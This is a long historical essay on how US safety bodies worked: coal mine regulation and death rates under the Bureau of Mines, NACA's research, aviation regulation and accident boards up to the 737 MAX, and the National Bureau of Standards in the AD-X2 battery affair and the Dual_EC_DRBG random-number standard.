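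An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in November 1968. By then doctors had established that coal dust was giving many miners "black lung", a progressive and often disabling disease. The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine and two at every surface mine. It introduced civil and criminal penalties for breaking the standards. The Bureau had 327 coal mine inspectors in March 1970, including trainees, and about 1,000 by the middle of 1971.

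The Act also set the first legal limit on dust in the air that miners breathed. It started at 3 milligrams per cubic metre and fell to 2 within three years. A federal health study of 1928–31 had already suggested a limit for miners of anthracite, a harder coal, and Bureau researchers later judged that limit about equal to 2 milligrams. The legal limit came forty years later partly because, until the early 1950s, many American researchers thought bituminous dust did not cause a disabling disease of its own.

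Research funding grew alongside the new powers. Congress raised spending on coal mine health and safety research from $1–3 million a year in the 1960s to $22.3 million in the 1971 financial year.

### What happened to the death rate

One disaster can distort a single year's figure, so the table below uses five-year averages, calculated from the official numbers of coal miners and deaths.

| Period | Federal powers over coal mines | Average deaths a year | Deaths per 1,000 miners a year |
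|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–10 | None; Bureau opens in July 1910 | 2,658 | 3.90 |
| 1926–30 | Research and advice | 2,178 | 3.11 |
| 1936–40 | Research and advice | 1,265 | 2.27 |
| 1947–51 | Right of entry and published reports | 834 | 1.73 |
| 1953–57 | Limited enforcement | 441 | 1.56 |
| 1965–69 | Limited enforcement, with small mines added in 1966 | 246 | 1.75 |
| 1975–79 | Full enforcement | 137 | 0.57 |

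The death rate fell by about 40 per cent during the thirty years in which the Bureau could only study and advise. State laws were also getting stricter, so the decline can't all be attributed to the Bureau's research. The rate barely changed between the early 1950s and the late 1960s, and fell by two-thirds in the decade after the 1969 Act.

Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, tested the effects of the Acts of 1941, 1952 and 1969 with an interrupted time series. This method compares the trend in a series of measurements before and after an event. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, rank it among the most powerful methods for cases where researchers cannot assign the treatment at random. For three laws, the usual equation is

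y = b0 + b1·t + (b2·L41 + b3·S41) + (b4·L52 + b5·S52) + (b6·L69 + b7·S69) + e

Here y is the death rate in a given year, t counts the years from the start of the series, and e is what the model leaves unexplained. L41 is 0 before the 1941 Act and 1 afterwards, so b2 measures any sudden jump. S41 is 0 before the Act and counts the years since, so b3 measures any change in the slope. The other two pairs do the same for 1952 and 1969. If a law made no difference, both of its coefficients should be close to zero.

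Lewis-Beck and Alford found that the 1941 and 1969 laws reduced the death rate by more than chance would readily explain, but they did not report such a fall for the 1952 law. A simple version of their equation, fitted to the official deaths per 1,000 miners, gives a similar pattern.

| Period | Slope (change in deaths per 1,000 miners, per year) | Change from the previous slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1932–41 | +0.02 (b1) | – |
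| 1942–52 | −0.17 | −0.19 (b3) |
| 1953–69 | +0.02 | +0.19 (b5) |
| 1970–76 | −0.17 | −0.19 (b7) |

The rate was flat before 1941, fell steadily for a decade, levelled off after the 1952 Act and fell again after 1969. This rough fit does not correct for the fact that one year's rate tends to resemble the next. Oddly, the rate first jumped by about 0.6 (b2) in 1941 and stayed high until 1944 before falling. Miners worked longer hours during the war, which would raise deaths per miner even if each hour underground was no more dangerous than before.

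### Did access and publicity work by themselves?

If the 1941 result is right, a government body can save lives by inspecting workplaces and publishing its findings, even without the power to order changes. Mines' use of rock dust provides some direct support for this. The share of mines using it hardly changed in the 1930s, when the Bureau had only its research to offer, but more than tripled in the 1940s. Published reports gave the union evidence to use against owners and showed state officials where their own inspectors were falling short.

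But the date of the law makes its effect hard to test statistically. The safety record was already good in 1941, before the inspections could have done much. *Coal-Mine Accidents In The United States, 1941* (Adams, 1944) reports that the fatal-accident rate that year was lower than in any other year since 1930 except 1933. The Interior Secretary had also ordered the Bureau to start publishing its reports on disasters in early 1940, so some of the publicity came before the Act.

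The union is another possible cause. In 1941 it won a safety clause in its agreement with the Appalachian coal operators, and in 1946, when the government seized the mines during a strike, the union obtained a federal safety code in the settlement. Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety*, a study of whether unions make mines safer, lists several ways they might, such as getting employers to deal with known hazards. Some states also made rock dusting compulsory during the 1940s. Federal publicity may have encouraged them, but owners in those states were obeying a law.

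I therefore consider the 1941 result moderate evidence that access and publicity helped, but weak evidence that they would have been enough without the threat of compulsion. Owners ignored nearly two-thirds of the recommendations, and they knew Congress might do more after the next disaster.

### Machines, smaller workforces and the sceptics

Mechanisation could explain part of the long decline. Machines replaced men with picks and shovels, and roof bolts came into use as the death rate fell in the late 1940s. But machines also brought new dangers. The Russell Sage Foundation blamed electrical equipment for more than half the deaths from explosions between 1929 and 1940, and found that mechanised mines produced far more dust. If mechanisation were the main cause, it would also be hard to explain why the death rate stopped falling in the 1950s and 1960s, when machines that cut and loaded coal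 continuously were taking over.

The number of coal miners fell from about 533,000 in 1940 to 133,000 in 1969, which accounts for much of the drop in total deaths but not for a drop in deaths per miner. A shift from underground to surface mining, which is generally safer, could lower the average death rate without making any mine safer. *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981* (Weeks and Fox, 1983) avoided this problem by looking at underground miners separately. It found no decline in their death rates from 1950 to 1969 and a significant decline from 1970 to 1980.

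The timing of the fall in deaths after 1969 is also persuasive evidence that inspection worked. The official death rate fell from 1.80 per 1,000 miners in 1970, when the Bureau was still recruiting inspectors, to 0.96 in 1972. The official count began to include office workers in 1973, which slightly lowered later rates, but this fall came earlier. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that the inspectors reduced deaths and injuries, while the fines seemed to have a negligible effect. Owners may have cared more about regular visits by someone who could close the mine than about the fines.

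The 1952 Act had no measurable effect on the death rate, even though many mines made changes, partly because it concentrated on disasters. Gas and dust explosions caused only about a fifth of coal mining deaths even in 1940, a bad year for explosions, so a law could prevent many of them and still leave the overall rate much the same. Henderson (1976), an economics dissertation, examined a "mine shift" and an "injury shift" as possible effects of the Act. The Act's terms gave reason to suspect both, since work could move to the small mines that were exempt, and owners could focus on preventing explosions at the expense of preventing the roof falls and haulage accidents that killed miners one or two at a time.

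Henderson also asked when the government has a good reason to intervene in mine safety. If miners know which mines are dangerous and can easily work elsewhere, dangerous mines have to pay higher wages, which gives their owners a reason to make them safer. This argument is weaker if miners lack information or have only one employer within reach. Publishing inspectors' reports would address the lack of information without giving anyone the power to close a mine.

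*Saving Lives or Wasting Resources?*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that there is no reliable evidence that the next major law, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, made mines safer. The official figures give this some support. The Act made the biggest changes at metal and stone mines, where federal powers had been weak. Deaths there fell from 0.80 per 1,000 workers in 1968–72 to 0.52 in 1973–77 and 0.35 in 1978–82, so the fall after the Act looks much like a continuation of the earlier one. This objection does not apply to the 1969 Act, because the death rate in coal mines had not been falling before it.

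### The division and closure of the Bureau

By 1970 the Bureau was researching mine safety, enforcing the law and helping the minerals industry to develop. It had separated inspection from technical research internally in 1954–55, and after the 1969 Act it put them under different deputy directors. In May 1973 the Interior Secretary moved enforcement into a new agency, the Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration, which took about half of the Bureau's staff and facilities. The official reason was that the duty to encourage mining might appear to conflict with the duty to police it.

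The death rate in coal mines had already halved between 1970 and 1973, while one bureau was still doing all three jobs. The worry about its dual mandate was reasonable, but the mandate had not prevented a large improvement once Congress gave the bureau strong powers and enough inspectors. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether a separate agency would have acted sooner or more strictly.

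In 1972 a fire at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho killed 91 people. The 1977 Act that followed moved the enforcement agency to the Department of Labor, renamed it the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), and brought coal and other mines under a single law. Researchers and inspectors now worked for different departments, but research could still lead to rules. In 1970 the National Academy of Engineering had recommended a portable breathing device that would give an escaping miner an hour of oxygen. The Bureau and private companies developed one, federal regulations required coal mines to provide it, and the devices began to reach the mines in October 1982.

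The Bureau continued as a research agency but grew steadily weaker politically. It lost most of its energy research in the 1970s. In 1994 a National Research Council committee suggested that the Bureau had declined because the mining industry's public image was worsening and because helping to exploit minerals was hard to reconcile with its parent department's responsibility for preserving public land. The Bureau proposed to shift money from safety to environmental research, on the grounds that the main safety problems of twenty years earlier had "largely been solved". The American Mining Congress, which had once campaigned for a federal mining agency, complained that the Bureau was ignoring the industry.

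Republicans promised to abolish the Bureau in their 1994 election campaign, and Congress voted to do so after they won control. The Bureau closed in 1996, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. Its safety laboratories at Pittsburgh and Spokane survived, with 413 posts, under the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research institute. The closure did not interrupt the work of MSHA's inspectors, who had belonged to a different department for almost twenty years.

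## Aviation: separate bodies for research, regulation and accident investigation, 1915–2020

While Congress was gradually turning the Bureau of Mines into a regulator, it gave aviation research, regulation and accident investigation to different bodies. The first was the research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which began work in 1915, eleven years before Congress passed a law to regulate civil flying. NACA had no power over manufacturers, airlines or pilots. In 1958 it became the core of the space agency NASA.

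### A committee and its wind tunnels

Charles Walcott, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, wanted a national aeronautical laboratory like those in Europe, but asked Congress for something much smaller. *Model Research* (Roland 1985), a critical history published by NASA, describes how Walcott got the proposal attached to a naval spending bill, which became law on 3 March 1915. The Act set up an unpaid committee of twelve, with $5,000 a year, to direct the study of "the problems of flight with a view to their practical solution". Seven members came from government, because the Navy Department had insisted on a government majority on the grounds that private members might have commercial interests. Manufacturers had no seat on the main committee for decades.

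The Act said little about a laboratory, but the committee soon obtained one at Langley Field in Virginia. Its main tools were wind tunnels, in which a fan blows air past a fixed object while instruments measure the forces on it. Air flows somewhat differently round a small model than round a full-sized aeroplane, so NACA's second tunnel, finished in 1922, used compressed air to correct for the difference. The third, which opened in 1927, was 20 feet across and could hold a real engine and propeller. It needed 2,000 horsepower, more than the local power stations could spare, so NACA ran it on two diesel engines from Navy submarines.

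Requests for research came from the armed services, other agencies, manufacturers and NACA's own staff. The committee accepted every military request that did not duplicate existing work, and sent proposals from everyone else to technical subcommittees. Joseph Ames, the physicist who chaired NACA from 1927 to 1939, thought researchers should help choose their own problems. George Lewis, the engineer who directed the research, wanted all staff proposals to pass through his office. Roland concludes that the resulting system may have lacked brilliance but gave NACA a rational and defensible way to choose projects. From 1926 NACA also invited manufacturers to Langley every year to see the work and say what they needed.

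### The engine cowling

At the first of these conferences, in May 1926, someone asked whether a metal cover, or cowling, could extend over the cylinders of a radial engine without making it overheat. The cylinders stick out around the shaft like the spokes of a wheel. Designers left them bare so the wind would cool them, but this caused a lot of drag.

Fred Weick, who ran the new tunnel, designed ten arrangements, ranging from no cowling to one that enclosed the whole engine. The team altered each cowling until the engine stayed about as cool as a bare one, then measured the drag. The full cowling overheated some cylinders at first. In the version that worked, air entered at the centre of the nose, metal baffles steered it over the hottest parts, and it left through a slot at a slightly higher speed. This design reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional cowling did.

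According to Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, the cowling raised the top speed of a Curtiss Hawk from 118 to 137 miles per hour, and that of a Lockheed Air Express from 157 to 177. The power needed to overcome drag rises roughly with the cube of speed. If the engine and propeller delivered the same useful power with and without the cowling, the Hawk's drag at any given speed fell to (118/137)³, or 64 per cent, of its earlier value. The same calculation gives 70 per cent for the Air Express.

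NACA published the results in November 1928 and put the cost of fitting a cowling at about $25. Three months later the Air Express set a record for a non-stop flight from Los Angeles to New York, and Lockheed sent a telegram giving NACA all the credit. But when NACA tried the cowling on a three-engined Fokker, it brought no benefit on the two engines under the wings. Weick's team then tested 21 engine positions and found that the best was directly in line with the wing. NACA shared this finding confidentially with the American armed forces and manufacturers, giving them a lead of several months over European firms. After 1932 nearly all American airliners and bombers used roughly this arrangement.

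Hansen also thinks that NACA's publicists claimed too much. Cruder cowlings already existed, a British government laboratory had developed a rival ring at about the same time, and manufacturers had to fit the cowling to each design. NACA contributed measurements that no single manufacturer had the equipment to make. Manufacturers used them without being legally required to because the cowling paid for itself, as roof bolts did in coal mines.

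### Why regulation went to the Commerce Department

After the First World War, anyone could buy a surplus military aeroplane and carry paying passengers, and one careless operator could frighten passengers away from all the others. Investors in air transport themselves pressed for federal safety standards, according to *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's regulator.

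NACA recommended such a law in 1918, and by 1920 it was proposing a new bureau in the Commerce Department to license and regulate civil flying. But that summer Walcott also backed amendments to a bill that would have given NACA a say in almost everything the government did in aviation. The new bureau would have had to send NACA its draft rules for criticism, and the Army and Navy would have had to send it their plans for buying aircraft. Thurman Bane, an Army officer, warned that NACA would be giving up "the very enviable position of the critic" to become the party responsible for aeronautics. John Hayford, an engineer and founding member of NACA, also thought it was suited to advising but not to administration.

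The bill failed, and for the next five years a dispute over whether to create a separate air force held up every later bill. Some versions would have moved NACA into the Commerce Department, so NACA opposed legislation that it otherwise wanted. In a letter reprinted in the second volume of NASA's *Model Research*, it argued that an agency serving several departments should not belong to any of them. By 1925 it had given up its wider ambitions, and Ames told a presidential inquiry that NACA wanted to stay "within our own fences".

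The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for regulating aviation and left NACA independent. The Secretary also had to investigate accidents and publish their causes. The first rules, issued on 31 December 1926, required a licence for every aircraft flying between states or abroad. Anyone who broke them faced a $500 penalty, which the Secretary could cancel, according to the FAA. The Act also required the Secretary to foster air commerce, so American aviation had a regulator with a dual mandate from the start. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, William MacCracken, the first head of the Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch, consulted the industry about rules while building light beacons and radio stations for it.

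### How research became an airworthiness rule

The design rule for gusts shows how a laboratory without powers could still shape the law. When an aeroplane flies into rising air, its wings suddenly produce more lift and have to bear more load. Designers needed to know how strong a gust to expect. From 1933 NACA got airlines to carry a small recorder that scratched the aircraft's speed and acceleration onto smoked glass. Pratt and Walker (1954), two NACA engineers, used these records in *A Revised Gust-Load Formula*. Federal airworthiness rules adopted their method, later in this form:

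n = 1 + (K × U × V × a) / (498 × W)

Here n is the load on the wing as a multiple of the load in level flight, U is the gust's speed in feet per second, V is the aircraft's speed in knots, and W is its weight in pounds per square foot of wing. a measures how quickly lift grows as the air meets the wing at a steeper angle, and K allows for the aircraft starting to rise before the gust reaches full strength. If K is 0.75, a is 5 and W is 60, a gust of 50 feet per second at 200 knots gives about 2.25 times the load in level flight.

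NACA supplied the formula and the evidence about how strong gusts were. The regulator chose the gust strength an aircraft had to survive and refused to certify any design that could not survive it. The airlines had little to fear from carrying the recorders, since NACA could not ground their aircraft.

### Manufacturers and the missed jet

Roland's main criticism is that NACA's independence made it politically insecure. It had no department to defend it, so it sought support from the armed services and manufacturers, who praised it to Congress. Its annual conferences favoured companies large enough to send people, which could use the results months before publication. By the late 1940s industry had three seats on the main committee, and Roland thinks industry came to dominate NACA's councils.

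The more damaging charge is that NACA missed the jet engine. In 1923 it published a study by Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the National Bureau of Standards, which found that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine at 250 miles per hour. This was correct, but Buckingham and most others who studied the question also assumed that a jet engine's turbine would be as heavy as factory turbines, although engineers could already have built lighter ones. In 1937 Ames told the government's budget office that NACA needed no extra research money for more powerful engines. Germany flew a jet aircraft in 1939 and Britain followed in 1941.

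NACA had repeatedly told Congress that it would anticipate the country's needs in aviation research, so it can't excuse its record on engines by saying that nobody asked it to do more. Its defenders could argue that engines were mainly the responsibility of the armed services and their suppliers. The services took their questions about jets elsewhere, and a National Academy of Sciences committee told them in 1940 that a gas turbine was hardly feasible for aircraft. Roland accepts part of this defence and judges NACA no better and no worse than the other American institutions involved. He also admits that he was "much more alive" to its shortcomings than to its virtues.

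In 1941, after General Henry Arnold learned of German progress, NACA set up a special committee on jet propulsion. Arnold kept the makers of piston engines off it because he expected them to resist a radical change. Three turbine manufacturers had seats, and the committee recommended development contracts for all three. NACA's own project used a piston engine to drive a fan inside a duct and burned extra fuel behind the fan. The military services turned the project down in 1943, and Hansen's *Exploring Unknown Technology* counts it as a notable failure.

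Power to regulate manufacturers would not have helped NACA here. It chose problems largely by asking its clients, who wanted better versions of what they already had. Because its wind tunnels were excellent, its engineers also focused more on the shape of aircraft than on engines.

### Accident boards

Under the 1926 Act, the Commerce Department investigated crashes that its own rules or radio beacons might have caused. In May 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids and management.

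In 1938 Congress moved civil aviation to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority and placed within it a largely independent Air Safety Board of three members, one of them an airline pilot. The Board investigated accidents and recommended changes but could not make rules. Its members quarrelled, and in 1940 President Roosevelt abolished it in a reorganisation and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules. Two months later an airliner crashed at Lovettsville, Virginia, killing 25 people and ending 17 months without a fatal airline accident. Investigators thought that lightning had probably disabled the pilots, which the old Board could hardly have prevented, but critics blamed the Board's abolition for the crash.

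Congress separated regulation from investigation again in stages. In 1958 it made the new FAA responsible for safety rules and left investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 1967 it created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate accidents in all forms of transport, but attached it to the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the NTSB from the department, effective April 1975. Congress declared in the Act that no agency could do the NTSB's work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other".

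Two accidents involving the DC-10 airliner showed why the NTSB's advice might need more weight. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario. The loss of pressure in the hold collapsed part of the cabin floor, which carried the control cables, but the pilots managed to land. Within a month the NTSB recommended changes to the door lock and vents to protect the floor. The head of the FAA instead let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, handle the door through voluntary service bulletins. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The FAA required stronger floors and better vents only after that crash.

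The NTSB still cannot order anyone to change anything, but it can take charge of wreckage, demand documents and compel testimony. It lets the manufacturer, the airline and the unions supply experts to an investigation, but keeps them out of the analysis. Courts may not use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies a little less reason to fight its conclusions. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation made to the department, and give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB then publicly grades the response as acceptable or unacceptable, and can keep a recommendation open for years.

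By the NTSB's own count, recipients have adopted a little over 80 per cent of its recommendations, whereas coal mine owners in the early 1940s carried out only 35 per cent of those made to them. The comparison is rough, but one likely reason for the difference is that many of the NTSB's recommendations go to the FAA, which can turn them into binding rules. The 80 per cent figure counts a change to a manual the same as the redesign of an aircraft, and it ignores delay. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996 and killed 230 people, the NTSB asked for measures to keep explosive vapour out of tanks, but the FAA did not issue its rule until 2008.

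### The regulator's two duties

In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire in its cargo hold and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. It was carrying old oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed without safety caps. After an earlier cargo fire in 1988, the NTSB had recommended smoke detectors and extinguishers in such holds, but the FAA had refused because it thought the cost would exceed the benefit. The NTSB named this refusal among the causes of the ValuJet crash. In 1998 the FAA gave airlines three years to install the equipment.

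The crash also drew attention to the FAA's statute, which still required the agency to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. Days after the accident, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña assured the public that ValuJet was safe. The airline stopped flying the next month, when FAA inspectors found serious deficiencies. Peña then asked Congress to make safety the FAA's only mission.

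In 1996 Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation and made safety its highest priority, though it still directed the agency to "encourage" civil aeronautics. It did not divide the FAA, as it had once divided the nuclear power agency to deal with a similar conflict. The legislators who settled the final text explained that they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

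### The 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. They act on the FAA's behalf, but the company pays them. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company also chose and managed them. By the late 2010s Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

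The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, set further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which used a reading from a single sensor and moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. At first MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees each time, and only at high speed. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but left the change out of the safety assessment it gave the FAA. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and react within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

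Faulty sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In October 2019 a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Transportation Committee, 2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It cited a 2016 survey in which 39 per cent of respondents, all Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, said they had felt undue pressure. But a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was sound in principle. It also doubted that certifying the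 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer.

These findings are compatible, because the FAA could follow its procedures and still miss the danger if Boeing did not point it out. Removing a word from the FAA's mandate in 1996 did not change this reliance on Boeing. Congress was also still pressing the agency to help manufacturers, and a law passed 24 days before the Lion Air crash directed the FAA to make fuller use of delegation.

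But delegation can't explain everything. In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. No passenger died in a crash of an American airline between February 2009 and April 2018, so the two MAX crashes don't show that the FAA was failing everywhere.

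In December 2020 Congress let the FAA continue delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees but gave the agency more control over the process. The FAA now had to approve each employee who would act on its behalf, and manufacturers had to disclose details of systems like MCAS or face penalties.

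## The National Bureau of Standards under pressure, 1953 and 2013

The National Bureau of Standards could test products but not ban them. In 1953 the Commerce Secretary forced out the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, after it found that the battery additive AD-X2 was useless. In 1988 the Bureau became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which later housed the government's AI testing centre. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that an intelligence agency had planted a weakness in one of NIST's encryption standards. In both cases, people outside the laboratory acted on its technical judgements, which gave somebody a reason to interfere with those judgements.

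### A powder for dead batteries

As a car battery runs down, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on its plates, and charging removes them. If a run-down battery stands unused for months, the crystals grow into a hard mass and the battery will barely take a charge. A mechanic can often revive such a "sulfated" battery by charging it slowly, with some discharging in between.

Since about 1915, firms had also sold chemicals that supposedly did this job. In *Battery Compounds and Solutions* (1931), the Bureau of Standards said it knew of more than a hundred. It had tested over a dozen and found none that helped. The circular dismissed the products as a class and named no brands.

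Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, was selling AD-X2 by 1948. He had developed it with Merle Randall, a respected retired chemistry professor. Their brochure claimed the powder would restore about 70 per cent of discarded sulfated batteries. The instructions also told customers to charge the battery slowly. If slow charging alone revives seven batteries in ten, a garage that follows the instructions will get the same result and may well credit the powder. Ritchie had many satisfied customers, including experienced battery mechanics.

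Ritchie asked the Bureau to exempt AD-X2 from its general verdict. The Bureau replied that it tested branded products only for other government agencies. According to NIST's official history, *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, it had tried AD-X2 privately in January 1949 but had still not admitted this in June. In August 1950 it broke its own rule against naming brands by letting the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that campaigned against false advertising, publish a statement that AD-X2 was no better than similar mixtures. The Bureau's own circular followed in January 1951, and Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 over the year.

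Ritchie was wrong about the powder, but he had some reason to complain about the procedure. A government laboratory had helped a private group condemn his product, and he had no hearing where he could contest the result.

### How the Bureau tested it

Chemical analysis showed that AD-X2 was almost entirely magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, better known as Epsom salts and Glauber's salt. The electrical tests mainly measured capacity (how much charge a battery could deliver) and charging efficiency (the charge it delivered as a share of the charge put in). A car battery of the time usually had three separate cells. The staff added the powder to one or two of them and left the rest as controls, so that treated and untreated cells had the same age and history.

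In 1952 Astin agreed to a test based on a procedure Ritchie had supplied. Half the batteries, chosen at random, received AD-X2. Only Astin knew which ones, so the scientists taking the measurements could not favour either group. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's experts examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. The Bureau reported in July that the additive had no beneficial effect.

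Ritchie rejected the result because of a change to his procedure. He had wanted the testers to replace some acid with water whenever the acid became too dense. But the powder made the acid slightly denser, so the treated batteries might have received more water than the controls. Astin thought he and Ritchie had agreed on a compromise, but he had nothing in writing.

Ritchie also had an ally on the staff of the Senate's Small Business Committee, who persuaded the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run its own tests. In December 1952 the committee issued a press release in which Ritchie's consultant said that MIT's results gave "complete support to the claims of the manufacturer". But MIT had drawn no conclusion about the product's commercial value, and it had used very dilute acid, of the kind found in a nearly flat battery. The Bureau repeated the work and could confirm only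 one of eight reported effects, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging.

### The dismissal of Allen Astin

Two agencies with enforcement powers relied on the Bureau's tests. The Post Office could stop the mail of a business it found fraudulent, and the Federal Trade Commission could order a firm to stop making false claims. Testing for such agencies cost the Bureau only about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 per cent of its spending. That October, Astin and seven of his scientists testified at a Post Office hearing, which Ritchie did not attend. On 24 February 1953 the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders, marked "Fraudulent".

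By then a new administration had taken office. Sinclair Weeks, the new Commerce Secretary, who oversaw the Bureau, had once led the National Association of Manufacturers. AD-X2 dealers had apparently revived an expensive battery at a company where he was a director. At the request of Weeks and the Senate committee's chairman, the Postmaster General suspended the fraud order after three days. Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, stopped the Bureau from sending out information on battery additives. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin to resign.

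Martin (2025), a historian of science, reports that Weeks accused the Bureau of acting prejudicially. Weeks told senators on 31 March that its scientists were not objective enough because "they discount entirely the play of the market place". This was a poor argument about batteries, since sales cannot show whether slow charging would have worked on its own. Weeks's better point was that an adverse finding from the Bureau could lead other agencies to stop a firm's advertising or its mail, and that a small business could hardly fight back. At a later hearing, Senator Homer Ferguson suggested to Astin that this amounted to regulation. Astin answered that the Bureau was "a fact finding organization" and that the other agencies did the regulating.

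A newspaper column revealed the dismissal on the morning of Weeks's testimony. Martin describes how dozens of scientific organisations then censured the dismissal. As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. This worried the government because many of them designed missiles and fuzes for the military and could easily get better-paid jobs in industry.

Weeks also needed outside scientists to review the battery work, but Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to set up a committee unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. In August he reinstated Astin permanently, as the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a statutory panel of outside scientists, had unanimously advised. Astin remained director until 1969.

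The Academy's committee reported that autumn. *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953), in Physics Today, quotes its findings that the Bureau's tests were "excellent" and that AD-X2 was "without merit". At the committee's request, the Bureau had also put an additive into three of six cells in its own power supply. After ten and a half years, the treated cells averaged 3.5 per cent of the capacity of the untreated ones. Three cells are too few to prove that the additive did harm, but it had not made them last longer.

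### What became of the enforcement cases

The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, two months before the Academy's committee reported. It said that competent scientists disagreed and that it had too little proof that Ritchie intended to deceive anyone. The second reason was sound, since Ritchie could have sincerely believed in AD-X2 even if it was useless. The disagreement among scientists came mostly from the Senate committee's press release. A witness from MIT had told the senators in June that MIT's experiments could not settle whether AD-X2 was useful.

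The Federal Trade Commission charged Ritchie with false advertising in March 1954. Over 103 sessions, its hearing examiner listened to the Bureau's scientists in Washington and to users in thirteen cities. He decided in November 1955 that the users' testimony balanced the scientific evidence, so the commission's lawyers had not proved their case. The full commission dismissed the complaint in 1956.

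Ritchie then began advertising that the government had tested and approved AD-X2. The commission brought a second case and in 1960 ordered him to stop. He also sued the government for $2.4 million, but asked for the case to be dismissed after seeing the evidence against him. The lawsuit ended in December 1961.

The Bureau won the scientific argument, but Ritchie kept his business. The scientists had tested whether the powder worked, while the Post Office had to prove intent and the trade commission's examiner gave weight to testimonials from people who had run no controls. As a laboratory without enforcement powers, the Bureau had no say over what the enforcement agencies accepted as proof.

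The affair also changed what the Bureau did. A second committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, praised the Bureau but recommended that the Commerce Secretary share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products, while the director kept to the science. The Bureau eventually gave up such tests, which protected it from another dispute like Ritchie's but also ended a service to buyers. On the committee's advice, the government also moved to the military the 2,000 weapons staff whose threat to leave had been one of Astin's best protections.

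### A random-number generator with suspect constants

NIST's trouble sixty years later concerned random numbers. Encryption software uses them to make secret keys, and most computers produce them with an algorithm called a generator. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state. At each step it calculates an output from the state, then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, and therefore the keys made from them.

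In 2006 NIST published a standard with a choice of four random number generators. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It used two published constants, P and Q, both points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure with its own kind of multiplication. The generator multiplied its internal state by Q to get each output and by P to get the next state. Working back from an output to the state would take impossibly long. But whoever chose the constants could first have picked a secret number, d, and made P equal to d times Q. Multiplying an output by d would then give the next state.

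The same trick works with ordinary arithmetic if one raises numbers to powers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose Q is 5 and the secret number is 3. Then P is the remainder of 5³, or 125, which is 10. If the state is 7, the output is the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17, and the next state is the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows the secret number can calculate 17³, or 4,913, which also leaves 14. The eavesdropper can then predict the next output, the remainder of 5¹⁴, which is 13. Anyone could find the 3 by trial and error in this small example, but that would not work with the real constants.

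The real generator also dropped 16 bits from each output, so an eavesdropper would have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which is easy for a computer. Dropping many more would have made the attack impractical. Researchers showed in 2006 that the outputs were also not quite random, and the same change would have fixed that too. The NSA said no change was needed, and NIST accepted this.

### How NIST came to rely on the NSA

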